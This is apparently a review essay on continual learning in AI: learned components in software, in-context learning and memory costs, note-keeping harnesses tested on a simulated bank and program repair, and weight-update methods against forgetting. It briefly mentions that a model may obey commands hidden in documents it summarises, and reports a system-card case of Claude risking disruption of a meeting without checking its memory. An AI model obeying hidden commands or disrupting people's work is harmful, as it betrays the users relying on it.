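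Continuous learning suits recommendation unusually well. People's interests can shift within minutes, whereas language barely changes, as Liu and colleagues point out. Because each user has a separate row, learning about one overwrites little of what the model has learned about another. Failures also do little harm. ByteDance backs up the training servers only once a day, and estimates that in a system with 15 million daily users, a server failure would lose a day's learning about 15,000 of them every ten days. It would matter more to a firm if an assistant forgot a day of corrections to its accounts. Monolith shows that a company can keep a very large model learning in production, but the model mostly learns what each user currently likes, not how to do a new job.

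### AI that rewrites ordinary code

Learned indexes, MLGO and Monolith all put a learned component inside a program. AI can also improve software by writing better ordinary code, which engineers then test and install like any other code. The software improves even though the model learns nothing, and the program can run without the model.

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, is a reinforcement-learning agent that built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, earning rewards for correct and fast code. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the routines, which were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The agent's network learned during the search, but the routines it produced are fixed.

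Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system that uses language models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. By the time of publication, the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the total.

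A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported gains deeper in the stack. Spanner, Google's main distributed database, periodically merges its files much as RocksDB does. A better rule for merging them reduced the data written per request by 20%. Ideas for new compiler optimisations cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of data that a program expects to need again), work that had previously taken people months. Databases of this kind therefore already contain code that AI has improved, although learned indexes are still hard to add to them. According to Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Google opened the tool to all its cloud customers in July 2026.

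The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this kind of progress, because a program with the same design runs no faster when a model writes it. The gains at Google came from searching through many designs and measuring each one.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, show how such a search could let software adapt to how it is used. They gave a small language model a recording of requests to a storage system and asked it for a rule to decide what a cache should discard. The model wrote 25 candidates in each of 20 rounds, a simulator scored them, and the two best so far served as examples for the next round. One winning rule, short enough for an engineer to read in a minute, gives an item 20 points for every past use and deducts points for age and size, with some adjustments for recently discarded items.

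Dwivedula and colleagues repeated the search on eight recordings, and each winner matched or beat 14 established rules on the recording that produced it. The rules also worked to some extent on other recordings. One beat all 14 on 48% of the 105 recordings in its collection, though an established rule called GDSF was better on average. When the pattern of requests changes, the operator can run the search again while the old rule stays in use. In the notation of the update rule, the cache rule is part of the persistent state s, and the weights θ never change. This is learning from use, but the search happens offline, and someone has to define what counts as a good score.

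Operating systems are also becoming easier to change in this way. *OSFoundry* (2026), a study of AI agents that build operating systems, notes that two Linux features, eBPF and sched_ext, let users run their own policies inside the kernel, the core of the system. Dwivedula and colleagues have generated rules for controlling network traffic that run in the kernel. These are research results, and it is not yet clear whether companies will trust AI-written policies in their own kernels.

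### Why the lower layers resist learned parts

A poor choice by a learned part does very different damage in different places:

| System | What changes | When it changes | What a bad choice costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index on disk | Lines fitted to the keys | When the database writes a new file | A slower search |
| MLGO | Weights of a small network | When users install a new compiler | A larger program |
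| Monolith | Rows for users and items, and network weights | Every minute for rows, daily for other weights | A badly chosen video or advertisement |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg | Ordinary code | When engineers install a new version | Idle machines |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | Ordinary code | When users install a new library | Wrongly sorted data, if testing misses the error |

When a learned component runs inside a program, engineers deliberately design the system so that a bad choice wastes time or space, or annoys a user, but doesn't corrupt data. MLGO's network chooses whether to inline a function, but conventional code does the inlining, so the compiled program is correct even if the network chooses badly. Only AlphaDev's routines could give a wrong answer, but they don't change in use, so engineers can test them thoroughly before release. A component that keeps learning may come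 to behave differently from the version that passed the tests.

Guarantees matter more lower in the stack because everything above relies on them. Processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, which stops many attacks. Zorn and Berger point out that language models have no equivalent. A model asked to summarise a document may obey a command hidden in it. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 275 papers on AI in software, hardware and chip design, and concluded that adoption depends more on the means of checking results than on how capable the models are.

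Speed is another obstacle. A language model may need seconds to answer, while a cache has to decide what to discard many thousands of times a second. Even a small neural network can be too slow or too difficult to integrate. For example, code that controls network traffic in the Linux kernel has to avoid the floating-point arithmetic that neural networks normally use.

An engineer debugging a hand-written rule can change the line responsible for the mistake. For MLGO, Trofin and colleagues suggest first adding the failing case to the training data and retraining, then looking for information the network lacks, and finally calling in a machine-learning expert. If a release can't wait, the engineer can go back to the old rules for the affected part of the program. Google DeepMind cites easier debugging as one reason for preferring readable code in Borg.

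The claim about the edge is right that little of the stack learns while it runs, and these obstacles explain why. It is more doubtful that this leaves large gains untouched. Experts have spent years tuning much of the code in the lower layers, and the improvements Google has measured there are mostly between 1% and 20%. Gains of that size are worth a lot to a company with Google's electricity bill, but they wouldn't make an old computer run like a new one. More specialised software has seen larger gains. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, sped up its machine-learned simulations of molecules about fourfold.

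## Learning without changing the weights: context and stored notes

Unlike ByteDance's recommendation system, a frozen language model can keep new lessons only in its context window or in what its harness stores. Both can measurably improve its performance. The evidence is strongest for specific rules that someone can write down, and much weaker for general skill at a job.

### How a model learns from its context

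A language model is a stack of layers, and the component that connects different parts of the text is called attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful at this point, the key represents the kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, then takes a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

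output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the weights aᵢ add up to one. In the travel-expenses example, the finance manager's correction is still in the context when the assistant reaches the next hotel bill. Queries from the bill match keys from the correction, so "the day of the stay" influences the answer.

Researchers have several explanations of how this amounts to learning, and each probably describes part of it. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that some attention units in small models use a simple mechanism: they locate an earlier place where the current token appeared and make whatever followed it there more likely to come next. These units formed quite suddenly, during the same period of training when the models became much better at using their context.

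Another explanation is that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it already learned in pretraining. In experiments from the same year, replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the models were picking up the type of task rather than the answers. But larger models could follow examples whose answers the experimenters had deliberately reversed, and recognising a familiar task can't explain that.

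A more ambitious explanation is that attention can carry out a learning procedure of its own. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each xᵢ may be a list, and the task is to predict y for a new x using a rule of the form y = w · x. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, the method that ordinary training uses to adjust weights. With step size η, this gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

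η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is attention without the exponential. Each example's answer is weighted in proportion to how well its x matches the new x. Small networks trained on problems like this behave much as if they were taking such steps. It is much less clear whether large models do the same with ordinary text.

If learning from context is mainly recognition, a frozen model can only rearrange what it already knows. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay about the prospects for learning in the weights, tentatively suggests something similar, though it acknowledges that a few examples can teach a model a new writing style or notation. The most impressive counterexample involves Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book in its context, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied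 the same book. Gemini had learned other languages in training, but it had to get nearly all of its Kalamang from the context.

On any of these accounts, the lesson exists only in the keys and values the model computes from its context. Once the server discards those numbers, the model can recover the lesson only by reading the text again.

### What a long context costs

The server keeps the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache takes up

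2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both keys and values, and a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. A typical open-weight model with about 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and uses 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, and a million tokens need about 328 GB.

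The weights of such a model take about 140 GB, so one full context needs more than twice as much memory as the model. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The 100 million tokens that Patel mentioned for six months of experience would take 33 terabytes. A million tokens of English text fill about 4 MB, roughly an eighty-thousandth of their cache, so notes take very little space to store but a lot of memory for a model to read.

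Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache. The example already includes one, because models of this kind typically have 64 query heads that share the 8 sets of keys and values. Without sharing, a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, stores a compressed version from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. This takes 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 0.07 MB a token. Other models give only some layers access to the whole context and restrict the rest to recent text or a fixed-size summary. If one layer in four kept a full cache, the 328 GB would fall to 82 GB, and storing each number in one byte would halve that. Open-weight models now commonly combine such methods. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish the details of their methods.

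Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts up to a million tokens of context, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch. At $10 per million input tokens, filling the window once costs $10. An agent that sent a full window in each of a hundred rounds would cost $1,000, though reusing the cache makes the later rounds much cheaper.

### Is long context an engineering problem?

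Amodei's view that longer contexts are a matter of engineering looks right for memory use, since known methods cut the cache severalfold without a new theory of learning. It is less certain whether models can make good use of everything in a long context.

Older models clearly could not make full use of long texts. In NoLiMa, a 2025 test in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words, GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that on BABILong, which asks a model to combine facts scattered through a long text, large models of the GPT-4 generation failed between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It also reports that a small research model with a different design, trained for the test, still scored above 90% at ten million tokens. Length alone is therefore not a fundamental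 barrier, at least when the task is to find and combine stated facts.

A model can also forget earlier lessons in its context when new ones are added. In another experiment the essay describes, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from their context, and those using ordinary in-context learning lost much of their Manchu after learning Kalamang. Freezing the weights protects what a model learned in training, but it doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting.

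When the context fills up, many harnesses have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites an experiment in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped instructions about how the agent should behave. Patel ran into the same problem with Claude Code.

Two methods, both consistent with Amodei's view, avoid filling the context in the first place. Context-Folding trains an agent to work on a subtask separately and keep only a short summary of the result, so it needs about a tenth as much active context. Recursive language models leave the long text in a programming environment, where the model can search it and run fresh copies of itself on the pieces. A reader commenting on the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* says this second method improved GPT-5's results at about the same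 median cost, though it took several times as long.

A test of customer service at a simulated bank fits his view less well. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents, and the best models complete only about 25% of the tasks when they have to search for the rules. Tablan and colleagues report that the best score rose to only about 40% when the prompt included the documents needed for each task. A longer context would not have helped with the remaining 60%, because the model already had the right text. Access to written rules is therefore not always a substitute for experience of the job.

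### How a harness learns from its work

A harness that learns between sessions runs a loop. The agent does some work and gets feedback, and the model writes down a lesson. The harness stores the lesson with a short description, and a later search brings it back into the context, where the model applies it through in-context learning. If new feedback shows that the lesson was incomplete, the model revises it. For example, the expenses assistant would add to its exchange-rate note once the finance manager explained how to treat deposits.

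The simplest form of this loop is a text file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Many programmers keep one for their coding agent, with pointers to longer documents that the agent can open when needed. Anthropic advises users of Fable 5, according to a copy on the anonymous site jc-aiwiki, to store one lesson per file with a one-line summary, record why it mattered, update existing notes instead of adding duplicates, and delete notes that prove wrong. Recording the reason directly addresses Patel's complaint about lost optimisations.

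A file that loads every time can't grow for ever, so larger systems keep a searchable store and retrieve only the entries that seem relevant. This saves context, but the system can't use a lesson that the search misses.

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, treats the notes as a playbook that the system keeps editing. One copy of the model does the task, another reviews what went right or wrong, and a third turns the findings into small changes to a list of numbered entries. Each entry includes a count of how often it helped or hurt. The designers chose small changes because a model that rewrites all of its notes at once can ruin them. According to jc-aiwiki, one such rewrite shrank the notes from about 18,000 tokens to 122 and cut accuracy from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was lower than the model's accuracy without notes.

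Some lessons are better stored as programs. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes a short program for each new skill, tests it in the game and saves it if it works. Later programs can call earlier ones, so a routine for making tools can use the routine for chopping wood. The expenses assistant could save a function that looks up the rate for the date of the stay. Code gives the same result each time and the harness can test it before use, whereas the model has to reinterpret a written note each time it reads it. But someone still has to decide which date to give the function when a guest pays a deposit in advance.

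### Learning a bank's rules from feedback

Tablan and colleagues used the simulated bank to measure how much such a loop helps. Their agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches the bank's documents and makes changes in a database. It succeeds if the final state of the database is exactly correct. The agent attempts each of the 97 tasks four times, and tries them all once before repeating any. The customer's wording changes between attempts.

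After each conversation, the learning agent writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and saves it in a store that starts out empty. In one version, the agent finds out only whether it succeeded. In the other, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The experiment measures the gain over the same agent with the document search but no memory.

| Average success over four attempts | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
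|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Learns whether it succeeded | 10.3% | Not run |
| Also receives corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reads the other model's notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The averages understate how much the agents had learned by the end, because they include the first attempt at each task. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The agents without memory stayed roughly level.

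Corrections helped Mistral Large solve new tasks much more than verdicts alone did. Without memory, it never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. However, it repeated successes more reliably when it had found them itself. After solving a task with verdicts alone, it solved the task again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. This is probably because, with verdicts alone, it was mostly repeating things it could already do.

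The stored lessons also worked for a different model. Tablan and colleagues froze each model's store after the run with corrections and gave it to the other model. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, even compared with its own final round. Claude also gained from Mistral's notes, though it is by far the stronger model. When the other model's notes contained the solution to a task that a model had never solved alone, each model succeeded about 31% of the time, although one of those figures is based on only seven tasks. A firm that changes its AI supplier may therefore be able to keep much of what the old system learned, which it could not do if the lessons were stored in the weights.

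One objection is that the agents were memorising answers, since they saw the same 97 tasks again and had been told the solutions. Tablan and colleagues reply, fairly, that the customer behaves differently each time and that an agent has to recognise when a rule applies. However, the agents learned how to handle particular requests and did not get better at bank work in general. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, its store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first-round scores were about the same with memory as without. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule.

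The feedback was also always correct, each version ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The gains on repeated tasks are still large enough to take seriously. Much office work consists of familiar requests in slightly different words, and an agent that stops repeating a mistake after one correction would address much of Patel's complaint.

### When a useful lesson does harm

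A lesson that helps an agent with one kind of task can make it worse at others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* with an agent that repairs faulty programs. The faults fall into nine families, such as errors at the ends of a range or in the order of results. After each round of repairs, the model proposes a written skill of up to 360 characters, which is kept or discarded based on a set of tests.

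Cheng and colleagues first compared two ways of using the same skills. Without learning, the agent averaged 0.775 out of 1 on hidden tests. When it applied a skill learned from boundary errors to every task family, boundary tasks improved by 0.398, but the worst-affected family fell by 0.461 and the overall average dropped to 0.713. When it used the skill only for boundary tasks, the average rose to 0.816. The whole loss therefore came from using the skill on tasks other than the kind it was learned from.

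They then let the agent learn over 27 sequences of 12 rounds, with the families in different orders, and it accumulated 63 skills. On a separate set of tasks at the end, it scored 0.862 with a skill for each family, 0.764 without learning and 0.743 with one skill shared by all. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong family's skill, it scored 0.686, so retrieving the wrong skill was worse than having no memory.

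The best results depended on labels identifying each task's family, which a real assistant rarely has. When a trained program had to choose the family instead, the average over the whole sequence fell from 0.848 to 0.810. The average with no learning was 0.793, so about two-thirds of the gain was lost.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how strict the system should be about accepting new skills. Its benefit from updates is positive only if

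π α G > (1 − π) β L

where π is the share of proposed skills that are good, G is the average gain from a good one, and L is the average loss from a bad one. The system accepts a share α of the good proposals and β of the bad. A strict test lowers β, but it usually lowers α as well. The strict rule accepted 63 skills, and none of them lowered the next score. A more lenient rule accepted 287, of which 11 did, and it finished at 0.953, well above the strict rule's 0.862. Bad skills were affordable because each could affect only one family. When all families shared one memory, the lenient rules did worse than the strict one.

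Under the strict rule, the agent never improved a stored skill. It returned to a family with a stored skill in 17 cases, and no replacement passed the tests. It collected lessons without refining them, although gradual refinement is most of what Patel values in his editors.

The benefit did not carry over to a stronger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Its average was 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with it, a negligible difference. The model could already repair most of the programs, so the notes could not help much.

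### Stronger models and longer runs

Stronger models sometimes gain more. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 percentage points from corrections at the bank, while Mistral Large gained 10.6, and Sonnet repeated its successes more consistently. Models are already familiar with program repair from pretraining, but none could have learned the bank's rules that way. Notes seem to help when they give a model information it lacks about the job and the model is capable enough to use it.

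Anthropic reported a larger difference in its announcement of Fable 5. It had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which a player builds a deck over many battles, with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gave no scores, so the gain may have been negligible for Opus 4.8 and small for Fable 5. We also can't tell whether Fable 5 wrote better notes or made better use of them. Giving each model the other's notes, as Tablan and colleagues did at the bank, would distinguish these explanations.

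If results like this hold up, they weaken the proposition that more computing power alone won't fix the problem.

Gains from practice may also be predictable. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents through about 38,000 hours of work on 134 tasks. Average performance fitted an S-shaped curve almost perfectly when plotted against the logarithm of time. In the middle of such a curve, each doubling of time helps about equally, so going from ten hours to twenty adds about as much as going from one to two. Eventually the gains level off. The close fit is for the average across all tasks, so a firm can't use it to predict how an agent will do on a particular job. The curve alone also doesn't show whether agents improved by learning or simply by having more time to try things.

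### Where the loop breaks

The loop can go wrong at the start, when the model writes the lesson. A failed task shows that something went wrong but not what. Tablan and colleagues therefore let the agent record only what to avoid when a failure came without a correction. They also discarded anything it tried to save mid-conversation, before the outcome was known. These precautions keep out confident mistakes but slow learning. The feedback in their experiment was also never wrong, an advantage few offices have.

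Correct lessons can become outdated. If the firm changes its exchange-rate rule in September, the note from March will make the assistant wrong, perhaps more consistently than if it had no note. Protecting good notes makes this harder to fix. At the simulated bank, the agent had instructions not to weaken a verified rule because of later experience, and to record any conflict in a separate note. That is sensible while the bank's policies stay the same, as they did throughout the experiment. In a real bank, the system would need a way to tell a change of policy from a mistake.

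A good lesson is also useless if the agent doesn't look it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and testing report for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, lists a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which held a solution. Loading every note each time avoids that failure but risks the opposite one, as with Kimi and its apples. Tablan and colleagues' agent chose when to search, and the harness reminded it to search at the start of each conversation.

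The hardest case for stored notes is skill that people can't put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example. A harness can get around part of the problem by storing examples instead of rules. A file with 20 rough cuts and the editor's final versions may convey a taste that the editor could never describe, because in-context learning can pick up unstated patterns. But examples take up far more room than rules, and the system has to choose which ones to show. The bank and program-repair studies don't test this, since a sentence or two could express the lesson in each.

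### The case that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the most detailed case that notes are enough. It relies on familiar tools: a long context window, short memories that the model always sees, and fuller documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it keeps more disciplined notes, totaling 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them.

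The essay argues that current notes are weak because they are hard to write. The model has to identify what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will understand a few words. Developers could train this skill directly with reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write notes, then new copies would use those notes on other tasks. The reward would be based on how well the copies did, with a penalty for longer notes. The essay suggests that about 89% of the new tasks should be similar to the first, 10% quite different and 1% identical. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

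It also offers a reason why machines might not need to learn as people do. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they have to store anything lasting in long-term memory. A model can hold several books' worth of text in its context and read documentation about as fast as a person recalls a fact.

By this arithmetic the notes would fit, but getting the model to ignore the irrelevant ones is harder. After 50 days at the faster rate, it would begin every task with 500 sets of memories in view, most of them about something else. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a similar shared memory lowered scores, and a single misplaced skill was enough to do harm. The plan therefore relies on models becoming much better at ignoring what is irrelevant. Claude's handling of the apple note is encouraging, but it involved only one note. At Fable 5's launch price, reading the memories would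 also cost $5 each time the model started without a cache.

### The case that they are not

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that notes and context management work and may achieve a lot, but doubts that they can replace learning in the weights. Training can change how a network represents things and form new concepts, while notes can only activate concepts it already has. If so, an assistant could collect ten years of notes on a company's accounts and still not understand them as an experienced accountant does.

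Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University who also runs the start-up NeoCognition, draws a similar line between intelligence and expertise. In AI Engineer's *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), he asks why an agent that can solve a difficult coding problem struggles with everyday digital work, and why each task uses so many tokens. He thinks both problems come from a lack of local expertise. A frozen model has to process its notes again for every task and then reason from them to an answer, whereas a trained bookkeeper doesn't reread the manual before each invoice. Su has a commercial interest in this argument, but his point about token use is sound. Saving a skill as code removes some of this work, but only for steps a program can handle.

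The evidence so far fits a position between the two. Stored corrections helped a lot when the same request came back, and they survived a change of model. At the bank they didn't help with requests the agent hadn't met, and in program repair they helped a model that lacked the skill but made no clear difference to one that had it. A better test of expertise would be to give an agent six months of varied work in one firm, then compare it with a fresh copy on tasks new to both. If the experienced agent did much better, the argument about new concepts would matter much less to employers.

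Even *Prosaic Continual Learning* doesn't predict that notes will make a model more intelligent; it says that improvement will come from the next release. It also points out that the division between the two routes depends on how often new models are released. If a developer trained each day's lessons into the model overnight, the notes would be needed only until the next morning.

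## Learning by changing the weights

Overnight training of this kind is routine, but it tends to damage abilities the model already had. Most research on the subject is therefore about learning without forgetting, and every remedy found so far has drawbacks.

### How an update overwrites an old skill

A training program sums up a model's errors on some examples in one number, the loss. For each weight it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

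new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A model with two weights shows what goes wrong. Suppose it does task A perfectly when w₁ = 1, so A's loss is (w₁ − 1)², and does task B perfectly when w₁ + w₂ = 0, so B's loss is (w₁ + w₂)². After training on A, the weights are (1, 0). The developer then trains on B alone. The gradient of B's loss is 2(w₁ + w₂) for both weights, which is 2 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers both weights by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.2), and after more steps they settle at (0.5, −0.5). The model now does B perfectly but no longer does A perfectly, because w₁ is 0.5 instead of 1.

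Weights of (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training didn't find them because the update doesn't include A's loss, so nothing in it favored keeping w₁ fixed and changing w₂ instead. In a language model, most weights contribute to many abilities, so training the expenses assistant only on corrected hotel bills could damage its French in the same way.

*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with discovering and naming this effect, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. In one of their experiments, a small network learned sums that included a one, then forgot most of them soon after training moved on to sums that included a two. Letting the weights change less protects what the network has learned but also makes it learn less from new training, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

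### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, steers training towards solutions like (1, −1). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the loss for moving weights that the old task depends on:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when weight i changes. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

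In the example, F is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because w₂ has no effect on task A. With λ = 1, the program minimises (w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − 1)², which is zero only at (1, −1). If the springs on both weights were equally stiff, the program would end at (⅔, −⅓), which solves neither task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Restraining all weights equally preserved much of its performance on the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it retained the first task and learned the second. They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting human level or better on a game as one point. Without EWC, the total stayed below one point because the agent never learned more than one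 game. With EWC, it learned several, though it also had a few weights reserved for each game and a component that recognised which game it was playing.

EWC has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 billion extra numbers. The importances are also only estimates. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that they are too low because the gradients used to calculate them shrink towards zero, and proposes a correction.

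### Replaying old data

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. In the two-weight model, training on A and B together means minimising (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂)², the same sum that EWC produced. The two match because the model is so simple. In a real network, EWC's penalty only approximates the old loss, whereas replay measures it on real data, which helps explain why replay has been so hard to beat.

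It is also the remedy with the best record in pretraining. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, developers can update a language model on new text by raising the learning rate again, gradually lowering it, and replaying a small share of the old text. In tests of models with up to 10 billion weights, the updated models matched those retrained from scratch on all the text. Experiments on years of web pages suggest that updating takes about a third to a half of the computation that retraining does.

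The main drawback of replay is that it requires keeping the old data. That data grows with the number of tasks and may include material that a company has promised to delete. A firm that buys access to a commercial model doesn't have the pretraining text to replay. The method also suits large batches of new text better than a single correction from a finance manager.

### Changing only a few weights

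LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, replaces a large grid of weights W with W + BA, and training changes only A and B, two long, thin grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 32 (the width of the thin grids), A and B together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but everything learned by training the adapter is lost.

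While the adapter is active, it affects every input, so it can still cause forgetting. Its small size also limits how much it can learn. A developer can train a separate adapter for each task, but the system then has to choose the right one each time. Cheng and colleagues' program-repair agent lost most of its gain to the same problem. Separate adapters for every customer also make a service more expensive to run.

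Sparse memory fine-tuning makes the changes even more selective. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model in which one layer looks things up in a table of a million slots. Each token uses only 128 slots or so, but some of those serve general purposes such as grammar, and training all of them still caused heavy forgetting. The researchers therefore scored each slot on how specific it was to the new material:

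score = share of current lookups that use the slot × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. If there are 1,000 batches and all of them use a slot, it scores zero no matter how often the new material uses it. A slot that accounts for 2% of current lookups and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores about 0.09. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time when the model is learning single facts.

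Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods.

The method needs a model with a memory table, which ordinary models lack. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that developers can add one to an existing model and still teach it facts with little forgetting, but their model had only half a billion weights. Lin and colleagues' model had 1.3 billion, and neither group taught its model a skill.

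### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. The usual way to teach a new task is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own answers.

Suppose that before training, the expenses assistant records a bill correctly as a sentence 60% of the time, correctly as a table 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 30%. Reinforcement learning that accepts both formats removes the errors and can leave the ratio of sentences to tables at six to one. Imitating an accountant who always uses tables pushes tables from 10% to 100%. Both methods reach perfect accuracy, but imitation changes the assistant's behaviour far more. KL divergence measures this change:

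KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Reinforcement learning scores ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, and imitation scores ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this explains the difference in forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. When reinforcement learning and imitation reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost intact, while imitation damaged them substantially.

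To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from outside, and one method in each pair also trained the model on wrong answers. The model forgot little with either method that used its own answers, even the one that only trained it to imitate its correct attempts. In a small image-recognition experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the network's behaviour least. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from staying close to the original behaviour, which it does by default.

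In that small experiment, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. (The 96% figure uses the divergence in the other direction, from old to new.) In the language models it explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained much less, between 34% and 58% in the small experiment. The two-weight model shows how this can happen, since (0.5, −0.5) is closer to the starting point than (1, −1) but does more damage to task A.

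### How the finding has held up

Later work mostly confirms that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning solves the problem. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models that learned one task after another by reinforcement learning forgot little, and switching to imitation brought the forgetting back. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-weight model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's existing circuits, the groups of units that carry out a particular computation. But the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

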